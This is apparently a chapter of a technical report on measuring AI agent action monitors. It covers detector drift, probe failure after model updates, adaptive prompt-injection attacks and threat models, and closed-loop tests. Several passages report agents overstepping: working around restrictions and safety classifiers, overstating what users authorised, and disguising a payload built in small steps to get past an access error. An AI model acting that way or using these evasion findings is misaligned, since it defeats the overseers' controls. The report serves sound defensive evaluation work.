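Piet and colleagues trained a detector based on the small model Llama-3.2-3B on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also tried retraining it every week, either on human labels for all new prompts or on the detector's own labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught.

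| Retraining | First month labelled, 0.1% false positives | First month labelled, 1% false positives | Only first week labelled, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.7% | 99.8% | 97.5% |

After a month of human labels, the detector could stay up to date by training on its own labels, with no further human labelling. After only a week of human labels, training on its own labels brought no gain at a false-positive rate of 1%, because its early mistakes became training data. The half-point loss in the last column comes from a single run, so it may be due to chance.

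Self-labelling also relies on gradual change. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset. Among the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

These results are for prompts rather than agent actions. A jailbreak is often recognisable from its wording, but whether an action is safe can depend on what the user authorised, so a monitor's own labels may be much less reliable for actions. Most of the measured drift also comes from changes in the popularity of 76 jailbreaks, many of which recur for months. Finally, the table holds the false-positive rate fixed, but a deployer can fix only the threshold, so the false-positive rate can change after deployment.

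### What changes around an action monitor

A prompt detector mainly has to handle changes in what people write, but an action monitor has to handle at least five kinds of change, and each needs a different comparison.

| What changes | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attackers hide instructions in calendar invitations | Attacks first seen before and after the monitor's development ended |
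| Users' tasks | The finance department starts using a coding agent | Familiar and new kinds of task in the same month |
| Tools | The company connects a payment service | Steps with old tools and steps with new ones |
| The agent's model | A new model writes long scripts instead of single commands | Old and new agent on the same tasks |
| The monitor's model | The provider replaces the model that the monitor runs on | Old and new monitor on the same stored steps |

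New attacks mostly cause misses, while new tasks mostly cause false alarms because unfamiliar work can look suspicious. A new agent model can change both error rates and the base rate, which is how often the agent misbehaves. The comparison for the agent's model resembles a test that holds out one agent, except that the new agent is the model that actually came next.

Several changes often happen at once. If a provider releases a new model and both the agent and the monitor switch to it, a jump in false alarms that week could come from either switch. A developer can separate the two effects by running the old monitor on the new agent's steps, as long as the provider still offers the old model.

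### When the monitor's model changes

The last row of the table is a particular problem for probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. A probe is trained on one model's activations. If the model changes and the probe does not, a given pattern of activations may mean something slightly different.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a model's embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. At a noise level of $\sigma = .02$, the AUC fell from .85 to .50, which is no better than guessing. They describe this noise as a rotation of about 1° and conclude that small model updates can silently disable a classifier. The classifier's confidence was above 80% in 72% of its errors.

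The noise was much larger than that description suggests. By their formula, every one of the embedding's 896 coordinates receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, while the embedding itself has length 1. The noise then has a typical length of

$$.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx .60,$$

which turns the embedding by about 31°. At half that noise level, or about 17°, Sahoo and colleagues report a loss of less than 5%. They also caution that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

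Real updates have done less damage to the ranking of cases. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and left the probes unchanged while the models were updated. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered the AUC by a median of .002 to .006. Light fine-tuning lowered it by .037, or by .057 when the model was already quantised. Losses varied by probe, reaching at least .05 in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuning tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 8 to 10 points after a third model was fine-tuned. In Duan's tests, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the updated models still contained the information the probes needed.

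A monitor can fail seriously after a model update even if its AUC stays stable. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but more safe cases cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of safe prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a publicly released successor. In 18 tests, the AUC never changed by more than .0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in another.

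The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. Most routine updates change less than that, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught still fell from 74% to 37% between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Missed prompts are harder to notice than false alarms, because users don't complain about them.

Fixing false alarms takes little work. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored safe prompts with the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% in all nine tests for which they report this fix. A developer of an action monitor can keep a set of safe steps for the same purpose. A monitor that answers only yes or no has no threshold to reset, so the developer has to revise the prompt or stay with the old model.

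### A forward test on agent logs

No one seems to have published a test that scores a frozen action monitor month by month on agent logs. Such a test needs logs collected over time, because a benchmark recorded all at once can't show drift, however a developer splits it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) makes the same point about security datasets in general. A company with a year of its own logs can run the test as follows.

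1. Give every step three timestamps: when the agent took the action, when someone settled its label, and when the agent version in use was released. Record the versions of the monitor and the tools too. Discard impossible dates, such as a step that is older than its agent.
2. Choose a freeze date. Develop the monitor using only actions and labels that existed by then. This includes its prompt, its training data and its threshold.
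3. Set aside some cases from before the freeze date, using a group split, and score the monitor on them. This is the reference for measuring decay.
4. Run the frozen monitor on each later month and record the miss rate and the false-positive rate, with the number of cases behind each.
5. Repeat with several freeze dates.

*Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the rule in step 2 to industrial intrusion detection. Each test uses only earlier attack campaigns to fit and calibrate the detector and set its thresholds. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the same rule to choosing between saved versions of a detector.

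The reference score in step 3, which *Drift Happens* (2026) also uses, prevents the common mistake of reading misses after the freeze as a decline in performance. If a monitor misses 20% of unsafe actions in the first month after the freeze, it may have missed 20% before the freeze as well.

Step 5 matters because the score from a single freeze date can be unrepresentative. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), a detector's F1 averaged .88 over eight forward splits, with a standard deviation of .06. The single split that trained on the first 75% of the data gave an F1 of .80.

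The main difficulty is collecting enough unsafe actions in each period. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 cases per period, which is easy to reach with safe steps but rarely possible with unsafe ones. If a monitor misses 3 of 20 unsafe actions in a month, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 3% to 38%. Most teams will have to pool data by quarter to estimate the miss rate, but they can still track the false-positive rate monthly or even weekly.

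### Planned updates and late labels

A frozen monitor shows how fast performance decays without maintenance. Most teams will update theirs, so a second run should imitate the planned schedule. Let $t_i$ be the time of action $i$ and $\ell_i$ the time when its label became known. An update at time $u$ may learn only from

$$\{\,i : \ell_i \le u\,\},$$

and the developer tests it on actions between $u$ and the next update. Using $t_i \le u$ instead would let the monitor learn from labels that nobody had yet.

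The delay can be long. Suppose a company updates its monitor on the first of each month and takes six weeks to settle a label. Attackers first use a new trick on 1 May. The label arrives around 12 June, after the June update, so the monitor isn't corrected until 1 July. In a simulation with instant labels, the monitor would be corrected on 1 June, which would halve the time at risk.

Malware studies show how much updates can help and how many labels they require. By retraining monthly on every new app, Kan and colleagues raised DREBIN's AUT over four years from .50 to .79 and DeepDrebin's from .49 to .82. This took 201,490 labels, or about 138 a day, while they cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. Labelling only the 1% of apps the detector was least certain about took 1,993 labels and achieved almost half of the gain.

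Even these figures are probably optimistic. Pendlebury and colleagues note that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. The simulated retraining used settled verdicts for apps that were only a month old, so its labels were better than any company would have had at the time.

The choice of cases to label also depends on where the labels come from. Concentrating on uncertain cases worked well for malware with correct labels, but a detector's own labels are least reliable on those cases. When Piet and colleagues retrained a detector on its own labels for the most uncertain half of the prompts, detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the detector they never retrained.

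Late labels distort the test results as well as the training data. People usually review a blocked action within days, but they may not discover a missed one until someone notices the damage. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of 100 unsafe actions every month. Of the 20 it misses, 5 are discovered within a month and the rest within six months. The measured miss rate is then 5 of 85, or 6%, after one month and 20% after six months. A chart drawn today would show a lower miss rate for recent months even though the monitor had not improved. The developer can avoid this by giving every month the same time for labels to arrive, for instance by leaving out the latest six months.

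### Models that have read about the test period

Testing a monitor forward in time requires an underlying model that predates the test cases, as well as a frozen prompt and threshold. Suppose a developer freezes a prompt written in January 2025 and tests it on logs from the rest of that year, but runs it on a model whose pretraining data extend into 2026. Those data may include descriptions of attacks that became public during the test period. This can happen even if the logs are private, since the model can learn about an attack from other sources.

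The jailbreak study may have this problem. Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, nine months after the last prompt in the dataset, and many of the jailbreaks were on public websites throughout 2023. If the model's training data included some of them, the rise in misses from 0.2% to 5.5% understates how fast a detector built in early 2023 would have decayed.

The cleanest remedy is to use a model whose pretraining cut-off falls before the test period. With a hosted model, this often means testing only on the last few months, because providers retire old versions. A developer can store an open-weight model and rerun it years later. Providers can also update a hosted model without changing its name. To detect this, the developer can have the monitor score the same few hundred stored steps every month, scoring each step several times. If the error rates on these steps change by more than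 their usual variation, the monitor has changed.

### Decay or a different mix of cases

A monitor's miss rate can rise even if the monitor has not become worse at catching any kind of unsafe action, because the kinds that are difficult to catch may have become more common. The developer can separate the two explanations by applying the first month's mix of unsafe actions to the later month's miss rates for each kind. The numbers in this example are invented.

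| Kind of unsafe action | Share in January | Missed in January | Share in June | Missed in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly dangerous | 80% | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| Slightly beyond what the user allowed | 20% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 12% | 100% | 26% |

With January's mix, June's miss rate would have been $0.8 \times 7\% + 0.2 \times 45\% = 14.6\%$. So only 2.6 points of the 14-point rise reflect worse performance on the same kinds of action. Retraining on new attacks would do little about the rest, and the team might gain more from asking users to state their permissions more clearly. The same calculation works for false positives, using kinds of safe task instead of kinds of unsafe action.

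The developer has to define the kinds of cases before looking at the later months, using facts such as the tool or the department instead of the monitor's verdicts. A kind that first appears after the freeze date has no January miss rate to compare with. Its cases belong in a separate row because they show how the monitor handles something new, and averaging them into an older kind would make the monitor appear to have gotten worse on that kind.

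## Testing against attackers who adapt

Test cases held out from one source or a later period weren't chosen with the monitor in mind, but an attacker who can watch the monitor's decisions will drop the attacks it catches and keep the ones it misses. If a monitor catches 98 of the 100 attacks on a list, its miss rate on that list is 2%. An attacker who discovers one of the two missed attacks can use it every time, and the monitor will then miss nearly all of that attacker's attempts.

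Let $m(a)$ be the chance that the monitor misses attack $a$, and let $A(B)$ be the attacks that someone with budget $B$ can find. A fixed list of $n$ attacks measures the first of these quantities, while an attacker who adapts experiences the second:

$$m_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(a_i), \qquad m_{\text{adaptive}}(B) = \max_{a \in A(B)} m(a)$$

The attack with the highest $m(a)$ differs between monitors, so testers have to search again for each monitor and each new version of it.

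### Fixed and adaptive tests of the same defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adaptive ones.

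The four defences most similar to action monitors were detectors that label text as safe or unsafe. Adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time against one and more than 90% of the time against the other three. These percentages may not carry over to action monitors, because the detectors read text going into or out of a model, whereas an action monitor judges what the agent does next, which an outsider controls only indirectly.

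*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test with a cleaner design. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace, and then tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so they did not depend on details of the tasks used to develop them.

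The way testers produce attacks can change a monitor's miss rate, even when the monitor and the tasks stay the same. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) measured miss rates from under 1% to 23% for one monitor, depending on how they produced the attacks.

### What a threat model has to state

An adversarial miss rate means little without a threat model, a description of the attacker the test imitates: who they are, what they know about the monitor, what they can change, how many tries they get and what counts as success.

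The table sets out the threat models of three tests. The first is a public competition on 13 models, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The second is Nasr and colleagues' test of the four detectors. The third, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, is a prompt-injection test of coding agents.

| | Public competition | Four detectors | Coding agents |
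|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 464 people competing for prizes | A search program and, separately, human testers | A program trained against earlier Claude models |
| Knowledge | The conversation so far and the exact action to bring about | For the program, the detector's verdict and confidence after each try | The 40 test scenarios, from training on them |
| Control | A fixed part of one email, file or web page | Text that the model reads | Text that the agent reads |
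| Tries | No stated limit | No stated limit | 200 per scenario |
| Success | The agent takes the action and its reply hides this from the user | The text passes the detector and the model obeys it | The agent follows the injected instruction |

Changing one row can change the result a lot. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on one of the twelve defences succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence's design, and 95% of the time when it knew the design. Keeping a monitor's design secret may therefore give a little protection, but a team shouldn't count on much.

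The definition of success matters just as much. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the published success rate is 8.5% because it excludes the roughly half of those cases in which the model's reply gave some sign of what had happened. A monitor that reads actions has to stop the harmful action whether or not the reply reveals it, so 16% is the relevant figure for the monitor's developer.

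### Agents that overstep

Many of the unsafe actions a monitor reviews involve no attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The known cases had minimal real-world impact.

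An agent that oversteps in this way is trying to finish its task and hasn't searched for actions that its monitor tends to miss. Evaluators should therefore forecast the monitor's miss rate from a representative sample of overeager actions rather than from adversarial tests. Auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions in one such sample.

The two are harder to tell apart once a monitor starts blocking actions. An agent that meets a refusal may try other routes until one gets through. In its monitoring of internal use, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in under 0.01% of monitored completions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Evaluators can't measure how often this happens from recorded steps. They need a closed-loop test, in which the monitor's decisions reach a running agent and change what it does next.

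### The arithmetic of repeated tries

The formula for false alarms over a session also applies to an attacker's tries. If each of $k$ independent tries succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in a hundred. To keep the chance over a hundred tries below 5%, the monitor and the agent together would have to limit the attack's success rate to about 0.05% per try.

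However, tries are rarely independent. The next table compares the formula with five measured results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* provides the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat provides those for Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. CAISI tried each of five attack tasks 25 times. The last row is from Anthropic's coding test.

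| Test | Success per try | Tries | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 17.5% (7 of 40 scenarios) | 45% |

The formula overestimates success in every row because an average hides large differences between scenarios. If four of CAISI's tasks succeeded 71% of the time and the fifth never did, the average would be 57% for one try and 80% for 25. CAISI did find that success varied widely between tasks. A better estimate applies the formula to each scenario's own rate $p_i$ and then averages the results:

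$$S(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

This still assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failure. An attacker who studies each refusal before trying again improves, so the true figure can be higher than either formula gives.

In deployment, a failed try can also end the attack. Suppose each failure carries a chance $c$ that someone notices and shuts the attacker out. Even with unlimited tries, the chance of success before that happens is

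$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,c}.$$

If an attack works 1% of the time and each failure carries a 5% chance of being shut out, the attacker has at most a 17% chance of ever succeeding, however many times they try. A monitor that raises an alarm therefore protects more than its miss rate alone indicates, as long as someone acts on the alarm. Attackers who can return under a new name, or who send the same email to a thousand inboxes, largely escape this limit.

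### Success against effort

Attack success depends on how hard the attacker tries, so testers should report it as a curve. The horizontal axis shows effort, such as the number of tries, hours of expert work or computing cost. The vertical axis shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attack has succeeded.

The share of tries that succeed is a poor measure of how well a system withstands attackers who adapt. In the public competition, only 0.5% of about 12,000 tries against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes rose roughly in line with the number of tries for all 13 models, so more tries would probably have produced more successes.

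An earlier competition shows how steeply attack success can rise with the number of queries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, from which the organisers selected the strongest attacks as a benchmark. With one query per target behaviour, these attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten queries they succeeded on nearly all of them for most models. The success rate is high from the first query because the attacks had already worked in the competition, so these results describe an attacker who has access to a good collection of attacks.

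An attacker's effort includes training as well as the number of tries. Anthropic's coding test used two attackers on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 tries on each. The second attacker had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of successful tries and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken. Probes here are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Both models used extended reasoning.

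| | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, no probes | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) |
| Sonnet 5, with probes | 0.09% (5) | 15.76% (35) |
| Opus 5, no probes | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) |
| Opus 5, with probes | 0.39% (11) | 18.21% (40) |

For Sonnet 5, the probes removed 70% of the weaker attacker's successes but only 19% of the stronger one's. A developer who tested with only the weaker attacker would have greatly overestimated how much the probes help. For Opus 5, the probes removed at least 80% of successes against both attackers, yet the stronger one broke all 40 scenarios within its 200 tries. How much the probes helped in that case depends on whether a real attacker would get 200 tries.

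The ranking of two systems can also change along the curve. With probes on and extended reasoning off, the weaker attacker succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 than against Opus 5 (0.20% versus 0.42%), but the stronger attacker succeeded more than twice as often against Sonnet 5 (37.51% versus 17.00%). Part of the difference between the models comes from a safety filter that passed many of Opus 5's requests to an older model.

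Comparisons also require equal effort against each system. Models that competitors have targeted tend to do worse on the resulting list of attacks, because some of those attacks were made for them. Anthropic therefore leaves such models out of its comparison. For the same reason, it matters which model the attacks were collected from. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and replayed them on others. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on other models, but none of those collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A list of attacks that defeated a weak monitor may thus be almost useless for testing a strong one.

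### Find, fix and verify

Testers usually attack a monitor to improve it, and its developers use those attacks to build the next version. After that, the same attacks no longer measure how well the monitor resists new ones. A project therefore needs one set of attacks for improving the monitor, another that the developers never see, and a sample of safe traffic.

1. Write down the threat model and divide the scenarios with a group split.
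2. Have testers attack the monitor in both groups of scenarios, with the same effort. Give the developers only the attacks from the first group.
3. Let the developers revise the monitor, then freeze it and its threshold.
4. Run the frozen monitor once on the hidden attacks.
5. Start a new campaign against the revised monitor, with the same effort as before.
6. Rerun the safe traffic to see how many more harmless actions the revised monitor blocks.

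Step 5 is necessary because the hidden attacks are a fixed list made for the old version, while an attacker who faces the new version will look for that version's weak points. The numbers below are invented.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, attacks the developers saw | 60% | 4% |
| Missed, hidden attacks | 60% | 35% |
| Scenarios broken by a new campaign | 30 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
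| Safe actions blocked | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The drop from 60% to 4% comes mostly from attacks that the developers had read. On the hidden set, the fix also stops some related attacks, but an attacker who starts afresh succeeds almost as often as before. The fix also makes the monitor wrongly block 5,000 more actions per million safe ones. A team that expects mostly copied attacks might still accept it.

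The safe traffic matters because a developer can always stop more attacks by blocking more traffic overall. Nasr and colleagues found that many of their successful attacks looked so ordinary that the detectors could not have flagged them without significantly more false alarms. Published results rarely separate the quantities in the table. Apollo Research's 7% for auto mode, for example, mixes seen and unseen attacks.

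Hidden attacks also become outdated. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, 2.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 tries on one version of a benchmark built from public competitions. The rate was 4.8% on the version that Anthropic used for Fable 5.1 a few weeks later, which had new scenarios and attacks. The test set-up had also changed, so the newer attacks may not explain the whole increase.

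### What a failed campaign establishes

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, as long as the success is real. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand because automated judges can be fooled in the same way as the defences. A campaign that finds no successful attacks suggests only that attackers with the same access, skill and budget would probably find none either.

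When testers fail to break a monitor, how much that shows depends on the testers. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while human testers collectively succeeded in all of them. If the team had run only the program, the other 31% would have looked safe. Developers can check the strength of a campaign by giving the same testers, with the same budget, a monitor with a known weakness. If the testers fail to break that one, their failure against the real monitor is very little evidence that it is robust.

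Worst-case tests can also overstate ordinary risk. Dziemian and colleagues' competitors saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to cause, which real attackers seldom do. The organisers call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks. The rates are an upper bound only because the competitors knew so much. They average over novices and experts, so an expert alone may do much better. Anthropic also calls its own test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk being caught each time they try. Although their own attacks succeeded, Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

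A deployer can take both points into account by keeping the threats separate. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of overeager actions and 90% of actions caused by a skilled attacker, and that skilled attackers cause 1% of all unsafe actions. The overall miss rate is then

$$0.99 \times 17\% + 0.01 \times 90\% = 17.7\%.$$

The adversarial result hardly affects this average, so it would poorly predict how many unsafe actions get through in an ordinary month. But the 1% may include the most harmful actions, and that share can grow, because an attacker who finds an attack that works on a company's payment agent has every reason to repeat it. The 90% is more useful for deciding whether that agent may send money without a person's approval.

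## Forecasting deployment error and checking it on live traffic

A deployer can combine separate error rates for each threat and each kind of work into a forecast. This also requires estimating how common each will be, which no benchmark can supply.

### Weighting test results by expected traffic

The deployer divides the expected traffic into strata, which are groups of actions that can be told apart before the monitor judges them, for example by the system an action touches. If the test found a miss rate $m_k$ and a false-positive rate $f_k$ in stratum $k$, the forecasts are

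$$\hat M = \sum_k w_k m_k, \qquad \hat F = \sum_k v_k f_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the stratum's share of all unsafe actions and $v_k$ its share of all safe ones. These shares can be very different. If a stratum makes up a share $t_k$ of all actions and has base rate $\pi_k$, then

$$w_k = \frac{t_k \pi_k}{\sum_j t_j \pi_j}.$$

The figures in this example are invented.

| Where the agent acts | Share of all actions | Unsafe per 100,000 actions | Share of unsafe actions | Miss rate in test | False-positive rate in test |
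|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local code and tests | 80% | 2 | 16% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Shared repositories | 15% | 20 | 30% | 12% | 0.8% |
| Production servers | 4% | 100 | 40% | 25% | 4% |
| Outside services, such as email | 1% | 140 | 14% | 18% | 4% |

Overall, one action in 10,000 is unsafe. The forecast miss rate is 17%, and the forecast false-positive rate is 0.4%. Weighting the miss rates by each stratum's share of all actions would give only 7%, because local work makes up most of the traffic but few of the unsafe actions.

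If each miss rate comes from $n_k = 100$ independent unsafe test cases, the standard error of the forecast is

$$\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{m_k(1-m_k)}{n_k}} = 2.1 \text{ points},$$

which gives a 95% interval of about 13% to 21%. More than two thirds of the variance comes from the production servers, so extra test cases are most useful there.

This interval depends on the shares being right. Deployers usually know where their agents work, but not where the unsafe actions will occur. If they know nothing about the $w_k$, they can only forecast a range from the lowest stratum's miss rate to the highest, here 5% to 25%, since a weighted average cannot fall outside it. Partial knowledge narrows the range. If at least half of the unsafe actions involve production servers, the miss rate is at least $0.5 \times 25\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 15\%$.

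### When reweighting is valid

Reweighting corrects only the proportions of the strata. It is valid if the monitor misses the same share of a stratum's unsafe actions in the test as in deployment:

$$P_{\text{test}}(\text{miss} \mid \text{unsafe}, k) = P_{D}(\text{miss} \mid \text{unsafe}, k)$$

The test therefore has to use the same monitor, threshold and input format as deployment, and its cases have to be about as hard as the real ones. If the production cases in the test are all blatant deletions, while the real ones are mostly changes that the user partly authorised, no choice of stratum weights will fix the forecast. A deployer can check for this by splitting a stratum further, for instance by how explicit the user's request was. If the miss rate differs a lot between the parts, the stratum is too coarse. Old test results are also suspect, because a monitor's performance within a stratum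 can get worse from month to month.

A kind of case that is absent from the test has no error rate to weight. If such cases make up a share $u$ of the unsafe actions, the monitor might catch all of them or none, so

$$(1-u)\,\hat M \;\le\; M \;\le\; (1-u)\,\hat M + u.$$

With a forecast of 17% and $u = 10\%$, the miss rate could be from 15% to 25%, before allowing for sampling error. Adding thirty test cases of the missing kind would narrow this range more than adding thousands of the kinds already tested.

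### When a block changes what the agent does next

Most of the test results used to forecast deployment error come from recorded trajectories. The evaluator notes the monitor's verdict on each step, but the verdict doesn't affect the next step, which is already in the recording. In deployment, an agent whose action is blocked may retry it in another form, find a safer route or stop.

The earlier formula for an attacker who may be shut out after each failure also fits an agent that may give up after each block. If the monitor misses 17% of unsafe attempts, the chance that one eventually gets through is 29% if the agent retries after half of its blocks and 67% if it retries after 90% of them. A limit on the number of blocks helps most when the agent is persistent. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row, which would lower the 67% to 39%, provided the agent does nothing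 else between attempts.

Agents sometimes behave like this. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that ran into an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. The agent disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then settled on an approach that respected the restriction. A recording that ended at the error would not include any of these later actions.

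#### The same monitor with different responses

Mou and colleagues measured how much the response to a flag matters by running agents on AgentDojo with TS-Guard as the monitor. In one set-up, a flag ended the run. In the other, called TS-Flow, the agent received the monitor's analysis and could choose another action.

| Agent's model | After a flag | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
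|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No monitor | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | The run ends | 0.95% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o | The agent gets feedback | 1.16% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No monitor | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | The run ends | 1.05% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | The agent gets feedback | 1.79% | 42.7% |

Ending the run and giving the agent feedback both stopped nearly all attacks, but the GPT-4o agent completed twice as many of its users' tasks with feedback. The set-up that ended runs also had a separate filter on the agent's input, so the difference may not be due to feedback alone.

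The content of the feedback also matters. Indirect attacks from Agent Security Bench succeeded 86.5% of the time against the unguarded Qwen agent, 26% when the agent received only TS-Guard's safety rating, and 7% when it received the full analysis. A test on recorded steps would give both kinds of feedback the same score.

Scores on recorded steps can also understate how well a monitor stops attacks. Safiron caught 56% of the unsafe AgentDojo steps in TS-Bench, but with feedback it cut successful attacks on the GPT-4o agent from 56.2% to 7.7%, possibly because an attack may need several steps and so give the monitor several chances to interrupt it. On Agent Security Bench, however, Safiron caught 33% of the unsafe steps, and between 62% and 66% of attacks on the same agent still succeeded. No fixed conversion from recall on recorded steps to attack success would fit both benchmarks.

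#### Guards that predict consequences

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guards that predict what a proposed action will lead to. They compared agents with no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction as advice, and agents whose actions a guard could block based on a prediction. When the guard blocked an action, the agent had to revise it, and the guard checked the new version.

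The table gives results without predictions, then with advice, then with blocking. Safety and completion are scores out of 100 on digital office tasks. The last column is the share of simulated household tasks that the agent completed and that the benchmark confirmed as safe.

| Agent's model | Office safety | Office completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23% / 24% / 22% |
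| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20% / 20% / 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28% / 29% / 21% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 28% / 22% / 26% |

Blocking made all four agents safer on office tasks, but two of them also completed noticeably less work. On household tasks, only the Gemini agent improved. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but gains in one environment did not predict gains in the other. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens on office tasks and three times as many on household tasks.

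Zhao and colleagues then inverted the predictions that the Qwen agent's guard relied on. The office safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with genuine predictions, while completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Ranking guards by closed-loop safety alone would have put the broken guard first. They also replaced the predictions with the real result of running each action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. Safety was then 84.7 and completion 78.3, so better information about single actions did not make whole runs safer.

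The effect sizes may not carry over to monitors such as TS-Guard, because these guards differ from them and the main comparison used the same model as both agent and predictor. But any monitor that can block actions needs a test of the same design. The developer runs each task several times with the monitor on and off, from the same starting state, and gives the agent the exact refusal text it will see in deployment. The developer then checks the final state for harm and completed work, and counts the retries.

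#### Simulating the tools

Such a test needs an environment in which unsafe actions do no damage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to simulate the tools for OpenAI's coding agents, drawing on roughly 120,000 internal trajectories. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that moment, past tool results and read-only network services. A judge model that compared real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

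A monitor's developer could use a simulation like this to let blocked agents continue. The simulation would probably be less realistic after a block, because the block forces the agent onto a different path, where the original run is a poor guide.

### Counting errors on live traffic

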